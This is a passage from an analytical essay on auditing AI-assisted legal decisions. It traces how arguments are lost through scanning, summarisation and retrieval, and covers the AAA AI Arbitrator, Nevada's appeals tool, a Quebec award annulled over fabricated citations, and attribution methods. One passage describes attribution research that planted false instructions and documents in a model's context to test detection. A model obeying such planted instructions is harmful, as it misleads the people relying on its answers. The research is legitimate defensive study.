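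Either way, role-reversibility is a poor guide to whether anyone considered Garrity's arguments. A juror who could easily end up on trial may still not listen to the defence. Mercy is relevant to argument D, which is in effect a plea for mercy, but the rules of his scheme don't allow the tribunal to grant it. The objection would have more force if the scheme had a hardship waiver.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a related argument that does not depend only on shared vulnerability and is perhaps the hardest for a functionalist to answer. When an authority sends someone to prison for life or refuses to pay for treatment that would save them, Susienka thinks that person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake in that particular life. A machine denies them this respect even when human experts would agree with every decision it makes. Susienka already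 grants that the machine may weigh the arguments correctly, so the functionalist cannot answer by pointing this out. This is the purest form of the dignity ground for the duty, and evidence about responsiveness cannot refute it.

Susienka limits the claim to high stakes, and people will disagree about whether $4,200, which is Garrity's rent, qualifies. A tribunal might try to satisfy both sides by having a named official adopt each of the model's decisions. But an official who signs without reading Garrity's letter is responsible for the decision in name only. If she reads it, checks the postmark and makes up her own mind, she has considered the case herself, and Nevada loses most of the three hours it hoped to save.

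## Tracing each argument from the submission to whoever decides

A referee cannot consider the postmark on Garrity's envelope if the mailroom threw the envelope away. It makes sense to check for such losses before asking what a model can understand, and the check doesn't require access to the model. A reviewer lists the arguments in the submission and looks for each one in the records of the process: the scan, the extracted text, the summary, the exact context that the model received, the draft and the signed decision.

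The reviewer should list the arguments in the submission before reading the decision. A well-organised decision makes its own list of issues look complete, so a reviewer who reads it first will find it hard to notice what it left out.

This check can show that a decision-maker failed to consider an argument, but not that it considered one. If an argument disappeared at the second stage and had no other route to the decision-maker, it had no effect on the decision. If it reached the last stage, the check shows only that it was present, which is the weakest standard for responding to an argument.

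### Systems with nowhere to put an argument

Some systems fail at the first step because they can't take in the argument. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before trial. Its formula uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, pending charges and past failures to appear. If a defendant missed an earlier hearing because she was in hospital, the formula counts the missed hearing but has no input for the reason.

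Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against benefit recipients from 2015 to 2019, had a similar defect. The agency took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned $13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and drew benefit for the second half. Averaging would show income of $500 in every fortnight on benefit, when the person had earned nothing. Recipients could send payslips to replace the average, if they still had them, but without payslips even a convincing explanation could not change the calculation.

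In both examples, the process as a whole could still have been fair. A judge who receives a risk score can listen to the defendant's account of her hospital stay, and an official can set aside an average. But then only the judge or official is considering the arguments, so the reviewer should ask whether that person had the time and power to depart from the number.

### Where a letter loses its arguments

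A language model can take in any argument put into words, but the systems built around these models usually have several stages, and each stage can lose some or all of the argument.

First, a clerk or the claimant uploads the papers, and can easily leave out envelopes, photographs or the backs of pages. Text-recognition software then converts the scans to text, and may misread a smudged date or skip handwriting. Some systems also copy details into fixed fields. If the "ground of appeal" field accepts only one entry, a person or program has to choose one of Garrity's four arguments.

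Next, a model may summarise the file. The best measurements of what summaries leave out come from medicine. Asgari, Montaña-Brown, Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians compare model-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (about 3.5 per cent) were missing from the notes and should or might have been included. The clinicians classed 286 of these omissions as major. Invented material was rarer, at about 1.5 per cent of the sentences in the notes. Fabrication gets more attention, perhaps because a reader can spot it from the summary alone, while finding an omission also requires the original.

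A summary can also mention a point but drop the detail that gave it force. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts. The models often dropped the qualifications that limited a finding, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. In law, an argument may depend entirely on such a qualification. Garrity wins because the notice came more than a year after the last payment. A summary that reduces this to "complains of delay" leaves out the fact he needs to win.

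This suggests a test for summaries. An argument has survived if a careful person who had only the summary could still decide the point correctly. "Notice dated 17 March 2026; last payment 3 March 2025" passes. "Complains of delay" does not. Here is how an invented process might treat all four of Garrity's arguments:

| Stage | A: wages counted twice | B: printed date | C: postmark | D: rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
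| Submission | Complete | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Scan | Complete | Complete | Date in letter, but no envelope | Complete |
| Summary | Complete | "Complains of delay" | Merged with B | Complete |
| Draft | Rejected for lack of a payslip | Absent | Absent | Rejected because hardship is irrelevant |

The draft correctly answers his two losing arguments but omits both winning ones. Anyone checking it against the summary would find little wrong.

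Another model asked to compare the summary with the letter may miss what the summary left out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava, Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability by giving models an original text and a copy with parts deleted, and asking what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, scored 69.6 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed deletions and false reports, with texts of only about 5,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention works by looking up things that are in the text, so it has nothing to look up where something is missing. Models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. A reviewer can get a similar benefit by listing the arguments first and asking about them one at a time, for example "Does this summary give the date on the notice?", which is much easier to answer than a general question about what is missing.

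Many systems also have a retrieval stage. The software cuts a collection of documents into passages and turns each into a vector. It turns the query into a vector too, and ranks the passages by how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the query's vector and $d$ is the passage's. Only the top few passages go into the context. If the software keeps five and the sentence about the postmark ranks sixth, the model never receives it. Retrieval can also miss the relevant law. Garrity's dates matter only because of the one-year limit, so if the software retrieves the rule on overpayments but not the rule on notice, the model receives the two dates without the rule that makes them his best argument.

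A model may still fail to use material that reaches its context if the context is long. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested models by hiding one fact in a long text and asking a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, a model might have to use the fact that a character lives beside the Semper Opera House to answer a question about who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent correctly with short texts and 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens. Hallam's appeal requires a similar connection, because the discharge letter doesn't mention good cause and the rule doesn't mention hospitals. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell as the input grew, even when the models could repeat the relevant passage word for word. The drop ranged from 13.9 to 85 per cent, depending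 on the model and task.

Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies with much stronger ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a system loses arguments today. They are more useful for deciding where to look for lost arguments. A stronger model also cannot prevent losses that happen before it receives the text, such as when nobody scans an envelope.

Small losses also add up. If $r_i$ is the share of the arguments arriving at stage $i$ that leave it intact, the share that survives five stages is

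$$r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3 \times r_4 \times r_5$$

If each stage passes on 98 per cent of the arguments it receives, about 90 per cent survive every stage. If the losses are independent, all four of Garrity's arguments have about a two in three chance of getting through. An agency that tests each component separately could find every one satisfactory and still lose at least one argument in about a third of its four-argument appeals.

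### The AI Arbitrator: parties who check the summary

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers private disputes, has built a check for such losses into its AI Arbitrator. It launched the system in November 2025 for construction disputes and, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page, now offers it for commercial cases as well. The system takes only two-party cases, both parties must opt in, and there is no hearing. According to the association's *AI Arbitration Explained*, the process does not suit complex cases, large claims or disputes that need witnesses.

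Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), each side uploads its statement, exhibits and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summary. It then produces an account of the case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on it. Next, the AI analyses the issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the AI selects from the association's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

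The launch announcement, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), calls the parties "the first level of human oversight". They are well suited to the job, since Garrity knows what he meant and has more reason than anyone to notice if the summary omits his postmark. If he confirms a summary that gives both dates, a reviewer has good evidence that the upload and the first summary preserved his arguments. Few courts offer a litigant anything like this. It at least partly answers the complaint in *Goldberg* that a letter cannot adapt to what the decision-maker finds important, because the parties can see what the system has picked out.

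The parties' confirmation of the summary is much weaker evidence of how the AI handles their arguments afterwards. They approve the summary before the AI analyses the issues, and they never see that analysis or the draft award. A model could describe the postmark accurately in the summary and then leave it out of the analysis. The association describes the parties' later comments as feedback for the human arbitrator, and doesn't explain whether the AI also uses them in drafting. If it doesn't, the draft may repeat an error that a party has already pointed out, and the arbitrator would have to catch it.

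Whether confirmation catches a distorted summary also depends on how well the party understands the case. A construction company's lawyer will probably object if "notice served after the contractual deadline" becomes "complains of delay". A claimant without a lawyer might accept the second version, because he did complain of delay. He may then find it harder to argue that the summary misled the arbitrator.

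A party who suspects that an argument was lost after the confirmation stage can, in practice, do little more than compare the confirmed summary with the signed award. The rules let the arbitrator correct clerical and calculation errors after the award but not revisit the decision. A party can pay for copies of case documents, except those that the association considers privileged or confidential. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any related lawsuit. Such terms are common in arbitration and protect the arbitrator's independence, but here they also cover the analysis done by a machine.

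The American Arbitration Association insists that a human decides every case, and its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any deficiency. In the rules, however, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". The two descriptions are compatible, but the second describes the arbitrator's position better, because she starts with a proposed result and drafted reasons and has heard from neither party. Whether she considers the arguments depends on whether she opens the submissions, which the rules do not require. The association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* says a good arbitrator must evaluate the competing arguments as well as summarise each side. It would be useful to know how often arbitrators change the draft's result, and in how many of those cases they found the reason in the original submissions.

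### Nevada: a hearing first, then a draft

Nevada's unemployment appeals process has a different order and different weak points. The claimant attends a hearing on Zoom, and the system takes in a transcript, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The AI compares the transcript with state and federal law and relevant cases, then recommends a decision to a referee, the state employee who hears appeals. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that the plan relied on retrieving material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals.

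The state approved the contract with Google in August 2024, but getting accurate rulings took much longer than it expected. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that when staff tried the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the appeal documents. The agency's director said staff had fixed both problems. The newspaper does not explain how staff fixed them or how many appeals the missing documents affected. The Associated Press' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) carried the story in March, when the launch was still weeks away. A later opinion column, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, reported that the agency had launched the tool and that claimants could not opt out.

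A trace should catch the missing documents, but the contract's accuracy target might not. The target requires state workers to judge the tool's decision correct in nine cases out of ten. The main facts are enough to guess the outcome of most appeals, so a tool that skipped a document in every file could still agree with the staff most of the time. The cases it got wrong would tend to be the ones where the skipped document mattered. A better target would count how many of the claimants' arguments reached the draft, whatever the result.

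Nevada has one advantage over the AI Arbitrator. According to The Nevada Independent, a referee conducts the hearing and then has to sign off on the ruling. If the same person does both, the one who decides has heard the claimant, as *Morgan* requires, before the AI does anything. She may remember an argument that the transcript garbled or the draft omitted. This protection is weaker for documents that nobody discussed at the hearing, or if she signs weeks later, after forty other hearings.

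The referee's review takes between 10 and 30 minutes, an agency spokesperson said, on top of the tool's five minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. As State Senator Skip Daly suspected, the tool may save no time in simple cases if the referee reviews properly. It saves a lot of time in complex cases, but those also have the most arguments that could be lost. Daly also worried about habit, saying, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

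### Who must do the considering when a person signs

Judges elsewhere already use AI in less structured ways. A review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen found courts using it for both judicial and administrative tasks, mostly without attracting notice, according to a Stanford summary of The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) traces its use in core judicial work, court management and dealings with the public in Brazil, China and the United States. If a model helps with a decision that a judge signs, it matters how much of the work of considering the arguments the judge can leave to the model. Courts had to answer much the same question about human assistants.

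*Morgan* lets American officials have subordinates sift the evidence for them. In Australia, the High Court dealt with a faulty summary in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A mining company had written to the government to correct a mistake about where its uranium deposit lay. The minister's department had the letters, but its briefing to him did not mention them. The Court accepted that a minister may rely on a summary. But if the summary leaves out a material fact that he is bound to consider, he has failed to consider it, even if he never knew it existed. The same principle works when a model replaces the department, so an official who signs a draft based on a faulty summary is responsible for what the summary left out.

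*Tickner v Chapman* goes further. In 1994 Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years after Aboriginal women said it would damage a sacred place. The statute required him to consider a report and the representations attached to it. Some of the women's evidence was in sealed envelopes marked for women only. He respected this and left it to a female adviser to read. The Full Federal Court held that he had not considered the representations. Staff could help him organise the material, but the law required him to consider it himself, so he had to know what the representations said and could not rely on an assistant's account in their place.

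In *Tickner*, the adviser may have understood the evidence better than the minister would have, but that did not help the minister, because his duty was personal. Where a statute names the person who must consider the submissions, that person does not meet the legal duty by relying on an AI model's reading, however good the model is. But the decision in *Tickner* depended on the wording of one statute, and many statutes let officials delegate.

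Courts can rarely see whether an official read the papers, so they look for indirect evidence. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the minister had personally cancelled two men's visas. The evidence showed that he had at most 43 minutes to consider hundreds of pages across both cases. The Full Federal Court inferred that he could not have given the cases the "active intellectual process" that the law required. In *Plaintiff M1/2021* (2022), the High Court of Australia warned judges not to use such phrases as an excuse to redo the official's weighing, but it still expects the official to read, identify, understand and evaluate the representations.

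Nevada's 10 to 30 minutes look short beside *Carrascalao*, but a Nevada referee may have spent an hour listening to the claimant, whereas the Australian minister had met neither man. The AI Arbitrator is a closer parallel to *Carrascalao* because the arbitrator knows the parties only from the papers. If the platform records which documents the arbitrator opened and for how long, that log would be more useful to a losing party than any assurance that a human exercised judgment.

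### Help and delegation: the Quebec award

A court has now applied these ideas to generative AI. A care home in Montreal claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. Arbitrator Michel Jeanniot heard both sides for half a day and dismissed the claim because the notice of dispute had missed a 90-day contractual deadline. The claimants had argued that such a short deadline violated public policy. Jeanniot rejected the argument, citing a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed, as Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* reports.

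Justice Sheehan annulled the award in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) because the parties had chosen a particular arbitrator and were entitled to that arbitrator's decision. Quebec courts may not review the merits of an arbitration, so he could not have annulled the award for being wrong. He also rejected the claimants' attack on the deadline, noting that the Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement. Like the Supreme Court of Canada, he valued writing reasons as a way to test one's own thinking, and an arbitrator who has a machine write them gives up that test.

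Arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks and translators, consult colleagues and work from the lawyers' notes. But they must remain responsible for the drafting, and nobody else may take control of the reasons. The judge connected this with the maxim that whoever decides must hear, which Hughes had used in *Morgan*. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* stresses that a false citation or some help with drafting is not automatically grounds for setting aside an award. In this case, the invented authorities were central to the reasoning, and the arbitrator had not checked them.

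The judgment is limited evidence about the duty to consider, because the court never decided whether the arbitrator had considered the claimants' argument about the deadline. The claimants had originally complained that he violated their right to be heard, but they withdrew the point during the hearing. Jeanniot told *Global Arbitration Review*, in remarks quoted by Mayer Brown, that he assessed the case and drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities without changing the substance. If so, he may have considered the argument fully and delegated only the task of adding authorities. The court's finding that he delegated part of the decision is an inference from the empty citations, though a fair one when those citations are the only legal support for the reasoning.

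It also depends on an unusually visible mistake. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without something as glaring as invented cases. If a tool cited only real cases, and cited them accurately, an arbitrator could sign its work unread and the award would contain no such error. As the tools improved, arbitrators would be more tempted to delegate and less likely to be caught. Citation checks are easy and worth doing, but they detect only careless delegation.

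Quebec's courts issued stricter joint guidelines for their own judges in September 2026, after press reports that a judge's decision had cited cases that did not exist. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, for some administrative work, and to find information within specified sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the parts of a decision that do so. A Quebec judge could not work as a Nevada referee does under these rules, because the AI draft in Nevada already contains the findings and the result.

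The guidelines are useful because a judge who writes first and uses the tool afterwards has to form a view of the arguments, which she can avoid if she is given a draft. But arguments can still be missed when she uses the tool to search specified sources, as the guidelines permit. If she asks where a claimant discusses good cause and the tool does not return the hospital letter, she may conclude that the claimant offered no reason. The guidelines require independent verification, but verifying an empty search result means going through the file, which is the work the search was supposed to save.

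### Checking the person who signs

Officials signed other people's drafts long before computers existed. The American legal scholar Adam Samaha, who has written about rubber-stamping, discusses "thoughtfulness audits", which would examine how much thought officials give to what they approve. The obvious measures are the time they spend, the documents they open and the changes they make, but all three are crude. For example, a referee who approves 98 drafts out of 100 may be careless, or may have received 98 good drafts.

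We would learn more if the agency planted errors. It could take twenty closed files in which one argument clearly wins, remove that argument from each draft ruling, and mix the drafts into referees' ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop any from being issued. Referees who open the original submissions should catch most of the omissions, while those who check only that the draft is coherent will catch hardly any, because a draft can be coherent without the missing argument. Airport security similarly puts fake weapons in luggage to keep screeners alert to something they almost never see.

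The design of the screen may also help. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that the interface shapes how judges use what a model produces. The screen could open with the claimant's letter and withhold the draft until the referee had noted the main arguments. This would preserve some of the benefit of writing first, but it would also use up some of the time that the agency bought the system to save.

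For a single file such as Garrity's, a reviewer can work through the following steps:

1. List each argument and its evidence from the original submission before reading the decision.
2. Get the exact context that the model received. If nobody kept it, the trace ends there, and the reviewer should not assume that the argument got through.
3. Mark each argument as complete, weakened or missing at every stage. A summary keeps an argument only if a careful reader could decide the point from the summary alone.
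4. Check that the legal rule behind each argument also reached the model.
5. Find out which version the party confirmed, and what the system produced afterwards that the party never saw.
6. Identify the person who decided, and establish whether that person held the hearing or opened the original papers, and what they changed in the draft.
7. If a central argument is missing, ask whether it reached that person by another route. If it did not, nobody considered it.

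## Taking an argument out and running the decision again

Even if a trace shows that both of Garrity's dates reached the model, they may not have affected its decision. The most direct way to find out is to delete them, rerun the appeal many times and see whether he wins less often. Nobody can do this with a human judge, who cannot forget a letter and decide the same case two hundred times. Engineers call the deletion an ablation, and the whole procedure is a removal test.

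The reviewer begins with the list of arguments from the trace and marks every passage that belongs to each one. For the postmark argument, the passages are the sentence in Garrity's letter, the scan of the envelope, and any later line that refers back to either. Everything else must stay as it was when the system decided his case: the model version, the instructions, the temperature, the retrieval database and the software that summarises the papers. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the reviewer is testing a different system from the one that decided his appeal.

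The reviewer then runs the complete file many times and counts how often Garrity wins, which gives a baseline. Next, the reviewer deletes one argument from the submission and runs the whole process the same number of times. The deletion has to come before the summary stage, because a reviewer who edits the letter but reuses the old summary may have taken nothing away from the model. The difference between the two win rates is the argument's influence, as defined earlier, which engineers call its leave-one-out score:

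$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Here $N$ is the full set of arguments, and $v(S)$ is the chance that the claimant wins when the file contains only the arguments in $S$.

Published tools usually measure something slightly different. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score as

$$\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $C$ is the context, $s_i$ is one passage in it, and $R$ is the exact response that the model first gave. One pass through the model gives the probability of a fixed text, so researchers do not need to sample hundreds of answers. But for an appeal it is better to count wins. Two decisions in Garrity's favour may have few sentences in common, while a decision for him and a decision against him may differ by only a few words.

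Scoring a fixed text can also hide an argument's effect. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that states a man's year of birth and then his age. If we delete the year of birth from the source, the age remains just as likely, because the model can calculate it from the previous sentence of the response. A chain of thought can hide an effect in the same way. If a reviewer deletes the postmark from the letter but leaves in place a chain that mentions it, the model still has the postmark. Each run therefore needs to start again from the file.

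### Garrity's appeal without the dates

Here are invented results for Garrity's appeal, with 200 runs of each version. Arguments A (the wages) and D (the rent) stay in the file throughout.

| Version of the file | Wins in 200 runs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 140 | 70% |
| Without B (printed date) | 138 | 69% |
| Without C (postmark) | 138 | 69% |
| Without B or C | 60 | 30% |

B and C each have a leave-one-out score of one percentage point, but removing both moves the decision 40 points against Garrity. As with the two marksmen, either date is enough alone. A reviewer who looked only at the leave-one-out scores would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored both.

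Chance alone could also produce a difference of one point. If two win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ each come from $n$ runs, the 95 per cent margin on the difference between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 200 runs and rates near 70 per cent, this comes to about 9 points. Removing the postmark might therefore lower Garrity's rate by as much as 10 points or raise it by as much as 8. The results of the single removals are inconclusive, but the joint removal has a clear effect of between 31 and 49 points.

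The table also shows that the model is not very good at this case. It rejects Garrity's appeal three times in ten when he has two winning arguments, and allows it just as often when he has none. The timing arguments plainly affect the outcome, but less than they should.

One way to give B and C their due is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint venture among the partners. Imagine adding the arguments to the file one at a time, and note how much each raises the win rate when it arrives. An argument's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of arrival:

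$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of arguments, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the arguments in $S$ come before $i$. These orderings matter only for the calculation. In the letter itself, each argument should keep its usual place, because moving it can also change the outcome.

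With A and D held in place, B and C can be added in only two orders. Adding B first raises the win rate from 30 to 69 per cent, a gain of 39 points, while adding it after C raises the rate from 69 to 70, a gain of 1. The average of these gains, 20 points, is B's Shapley value, and the same calculation gives 20 for C. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, which here is 40 points. The margin of error on each value is about 6 points, so both are clearly above zero, unlike the leave-one-out scores.

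The 20 points are the postmark's share of a joint effect, which the Shapley value divides equally by convention, though a sensible one. They don't predict what would have happened if Garrity had left the postmark out of his letter, when his chances would have fallen by only about one point. A court would probably learn more from the raw comparison, that he wins 69 per cent of the time with either date and 30 per cent with neither. This suggests testing duplicated arguments by adding each one alone to a file that has none of its duplicates, as well as removing it from the complete file.

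### Searching a long file

Four arguments make 16 possible versions of the file. At 200 runs each, that is 3,200 runs, and a reviewer could do them all. Ten arguments make 1,024 versions, and forty make about a trillion. Nobody can run every version of a long submission, so researchers estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of orders.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prove a limit on how far a sampled Shapley estimate is likely to be from the true value. Their system trains a small separate network to choose useful sentences for a model, so its scores do not explain any particular decision, but the sampling method is general. They typically use 50 random orders for about ten sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, their formula then guarantees only that the sampling error is below about 0.49, with 95 per cent confidence. The actual error is usually much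 smaller than this worst-case limit, and the paper recommends more samples. Still, anyone using a Shapley estimate as evidence should ask how many orders went into it.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, also uses random removals but fits a simpler formula to the results. The software makes, say, 32 edited versions of the context, keeping or deleting each sentence at the toss of a coin. For each version $S$, it records the probability $p(S)$ of the original response. Then it looks for a weight $w_i$ for each sentence such that

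$$\ln\frac{p(S)}{1-p(S)}\approx b+\sum_{i\in S}w_i$$

The left-hand side converts probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, to a scale with no limits, where adding up effects makes more sense. LASSO fits the weights and sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which is also why the method needs few versions. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across three sets of question-answering and summarisation tasks, the method with 32 versions consistently matched or beat leave-one-out scores and several other methods at finding the sentences that mattered.

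The formula assumes that effects add up, and duplicated arguments break this assumption, as the paper acknowledges. In Garrity's case, using plain percentages for simplicity, the best-fitting weights for B and C are 20 points each. The formula then predicts that he wins about 40 per cent of the time with neither date, 60 per cent with one and 80 per cent with both, but the actual rates are 30, 69 and 70. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few edited versions out of the fit and checking whether the weights predict their results, which would catch this problem. An auditor should insist on this check, because the weights alone don't show whether the formula fits.

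*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches by elimination instead. To find the five passages that contributed most, it splits the context into up to ten groups and scores each group, for example by its Shapley value. It keeps the best five groups, halves each, and repeats until every group is a single passage. The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the context.

To test this, they needed cases where they already knew which passages were responsible. So they planted the same false instruction at five random places in documents of about 11,000 words, and in another test planted five false documents among the material a model had retrieved. When the model gave the false answer, they used each method to look for the planted text. The table gives each method's precision, the share of the passages it picked that were planted.

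| Method | Planted instructions | Planted documents | Seconds per case (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 24% | 192 |
| Shapley, by sampling | 68% | 82% | 456 |
| ContextCite | 72% | 83% | 411 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 89% | 404 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 87% | 4 |

Leave-one-out did badly for the same reason it fails on Garrity's dates: when there are five copies of an instruction, deleting one changes little. The last row shows a more surprising result. Giving the model one passage at a time, to see which could produce the answer alone, did as well as TracLLM on the planted instructions with a hundredth of the computation. The tests favour this method because each planted text could usually produce the answer alone. It would fail where an argument needs two facts together, such as the date of the notice and the date of the last payment. A reviewer who tries both removing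 and adding passages covers both situations with fairly little computation.

 

TracLLM also averages only the largest contributions that a passage makes, for example the top fifth, so that orders in which the passage is added too early to help do not lower its score. This is reasonable when the software can read exact probabilities, but it would be an odd choice for an audit. If a reviewer estimates win rates by counting outcomes, the largest contributions will include lucky runs, and an argument with no effect will get a positive score.

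### Telling an effect from chance

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for repeated runs. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split. They had a model reduce each to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They put every question to each of three leading models 20 times, with identical text and the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners across runs on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users could not lower, was also inconsistent on 14 of the 50 questions it was given.

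Because the models are proprietary, nobody outside the companies can be sure of the cause. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A cloud service may also send the same request to different machines. When two outcomes are almost equally likely, a tiny difference may change the answer.

Developers have replaced all four models since, and the cases were hard by design. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret legal language, points out that the task required models to account for every issue in a case, and that a narrower question might give steadier answers. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would change its answer on a simple appeal about dates, but they do show that a reviewer has to measure the noise. Even 20 identical answers don't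 rule it out, since a model that gives the other answer up to 14 per cent of the time could plausibly produce them.

In Garrity's case, a single before-and-after comparison shows almost nothing because of the noise. If he wins 70 per cent of the time, two runs of the same complete file will disagree 42 per cent of the time. An agency that deleted the postmark, ran the file once and got the same result therefore couldn't conclude that the postmark made no difference, and a claimant who got a different result couldn't conclude that it did.

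More runs shrink the margin of error, but slowly. Reducing it from 9 points to 1 would take about 16,000 runs of each version. The reviewer would do better to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and choose the number of runs to suit. Two hundred runs of each version is on the low side even for a 10-point effect, which the reviewer would miss more than two times in five. The reviewer should also decide in advance which removals to compare. Trying every possible removal of four arguments means making 15 comparisons, and about one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance when nothing has changed.

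Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also asked a legal expert to read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked different winners. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments or interests differently. A system may therefore address the arguments every time and still reach different decisions from run to run. Losing an appeal because of this variation would be a separate and serious complaint.

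### Points the model would have found anyway

An argument can also score zero because the model did not need the party to make it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by training models further on one collection of cybersecurity documents and holding back another. They then asked 1,987 questions, each with six supporting passages, three from each collection.

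Whether a passage supports the answer doesn't depend on whether the model has seen the material before, but the methods ranked the passages quite differently before and after the extra training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 for the four methods, which included ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM. The researchers also adapted the methods to tell which passages the model had already learned. The best got 52 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Deleting a passage removes the text but not what the model learned in training.

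In an appeal, this matters more for law than for facts. The model could not have learned from its training text that Ruth Hallam was in hospital on 14 May. But if her lawyer had cited a famous case on good cause, the model might have applied it without the citation. Taking the citation out would then change nothing, even if the case decided the appeal.

The rest of the file can have the same effect. Garrity still wins 30 per cent of the time with both dates removed, possibly because the agency's own records show when it issued the notice. The model may sometimes pick up the delay from those records without his help. If so, it has taken the delay into account, and the low score for Garrity's version of the point is not a sign of neglect. That should satisfy someone who values hearings for their accuracy, but it may be less satisfying to someone who thinks the hearing matters because Garrity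 takes part in it.

Trinh and colleagues compare four conditions that a reviewer can also use: the full context, no context, the context without its top passages, and the top passages alone. Removing the passages shows whether they were necessary, and using them alone shows whether they were sufficient. With the largest model they tested, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest recovered the whole benefit of the context when used alone, but removing them eliminated only 44 per cent of it. In Garrity's case, the reviewer would add a run without his letter, and another with the letter but with the issue date removed from the agency's records. If he wins about as often without his letter as with it, the reviewer cannot tell from the removal scores whether the model used what he wrote.

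### What a deletion leaves behind

Deleting sentences can damage the ones that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. After a deletion, Garrity's letter might promise four points but contain three, or still say that the envelope "also" shows the notice was late. A model could treat the gap as carelessness or as a sign that he had abandoned a point, and the win rate would fall for reasons unrelated to the postmark.

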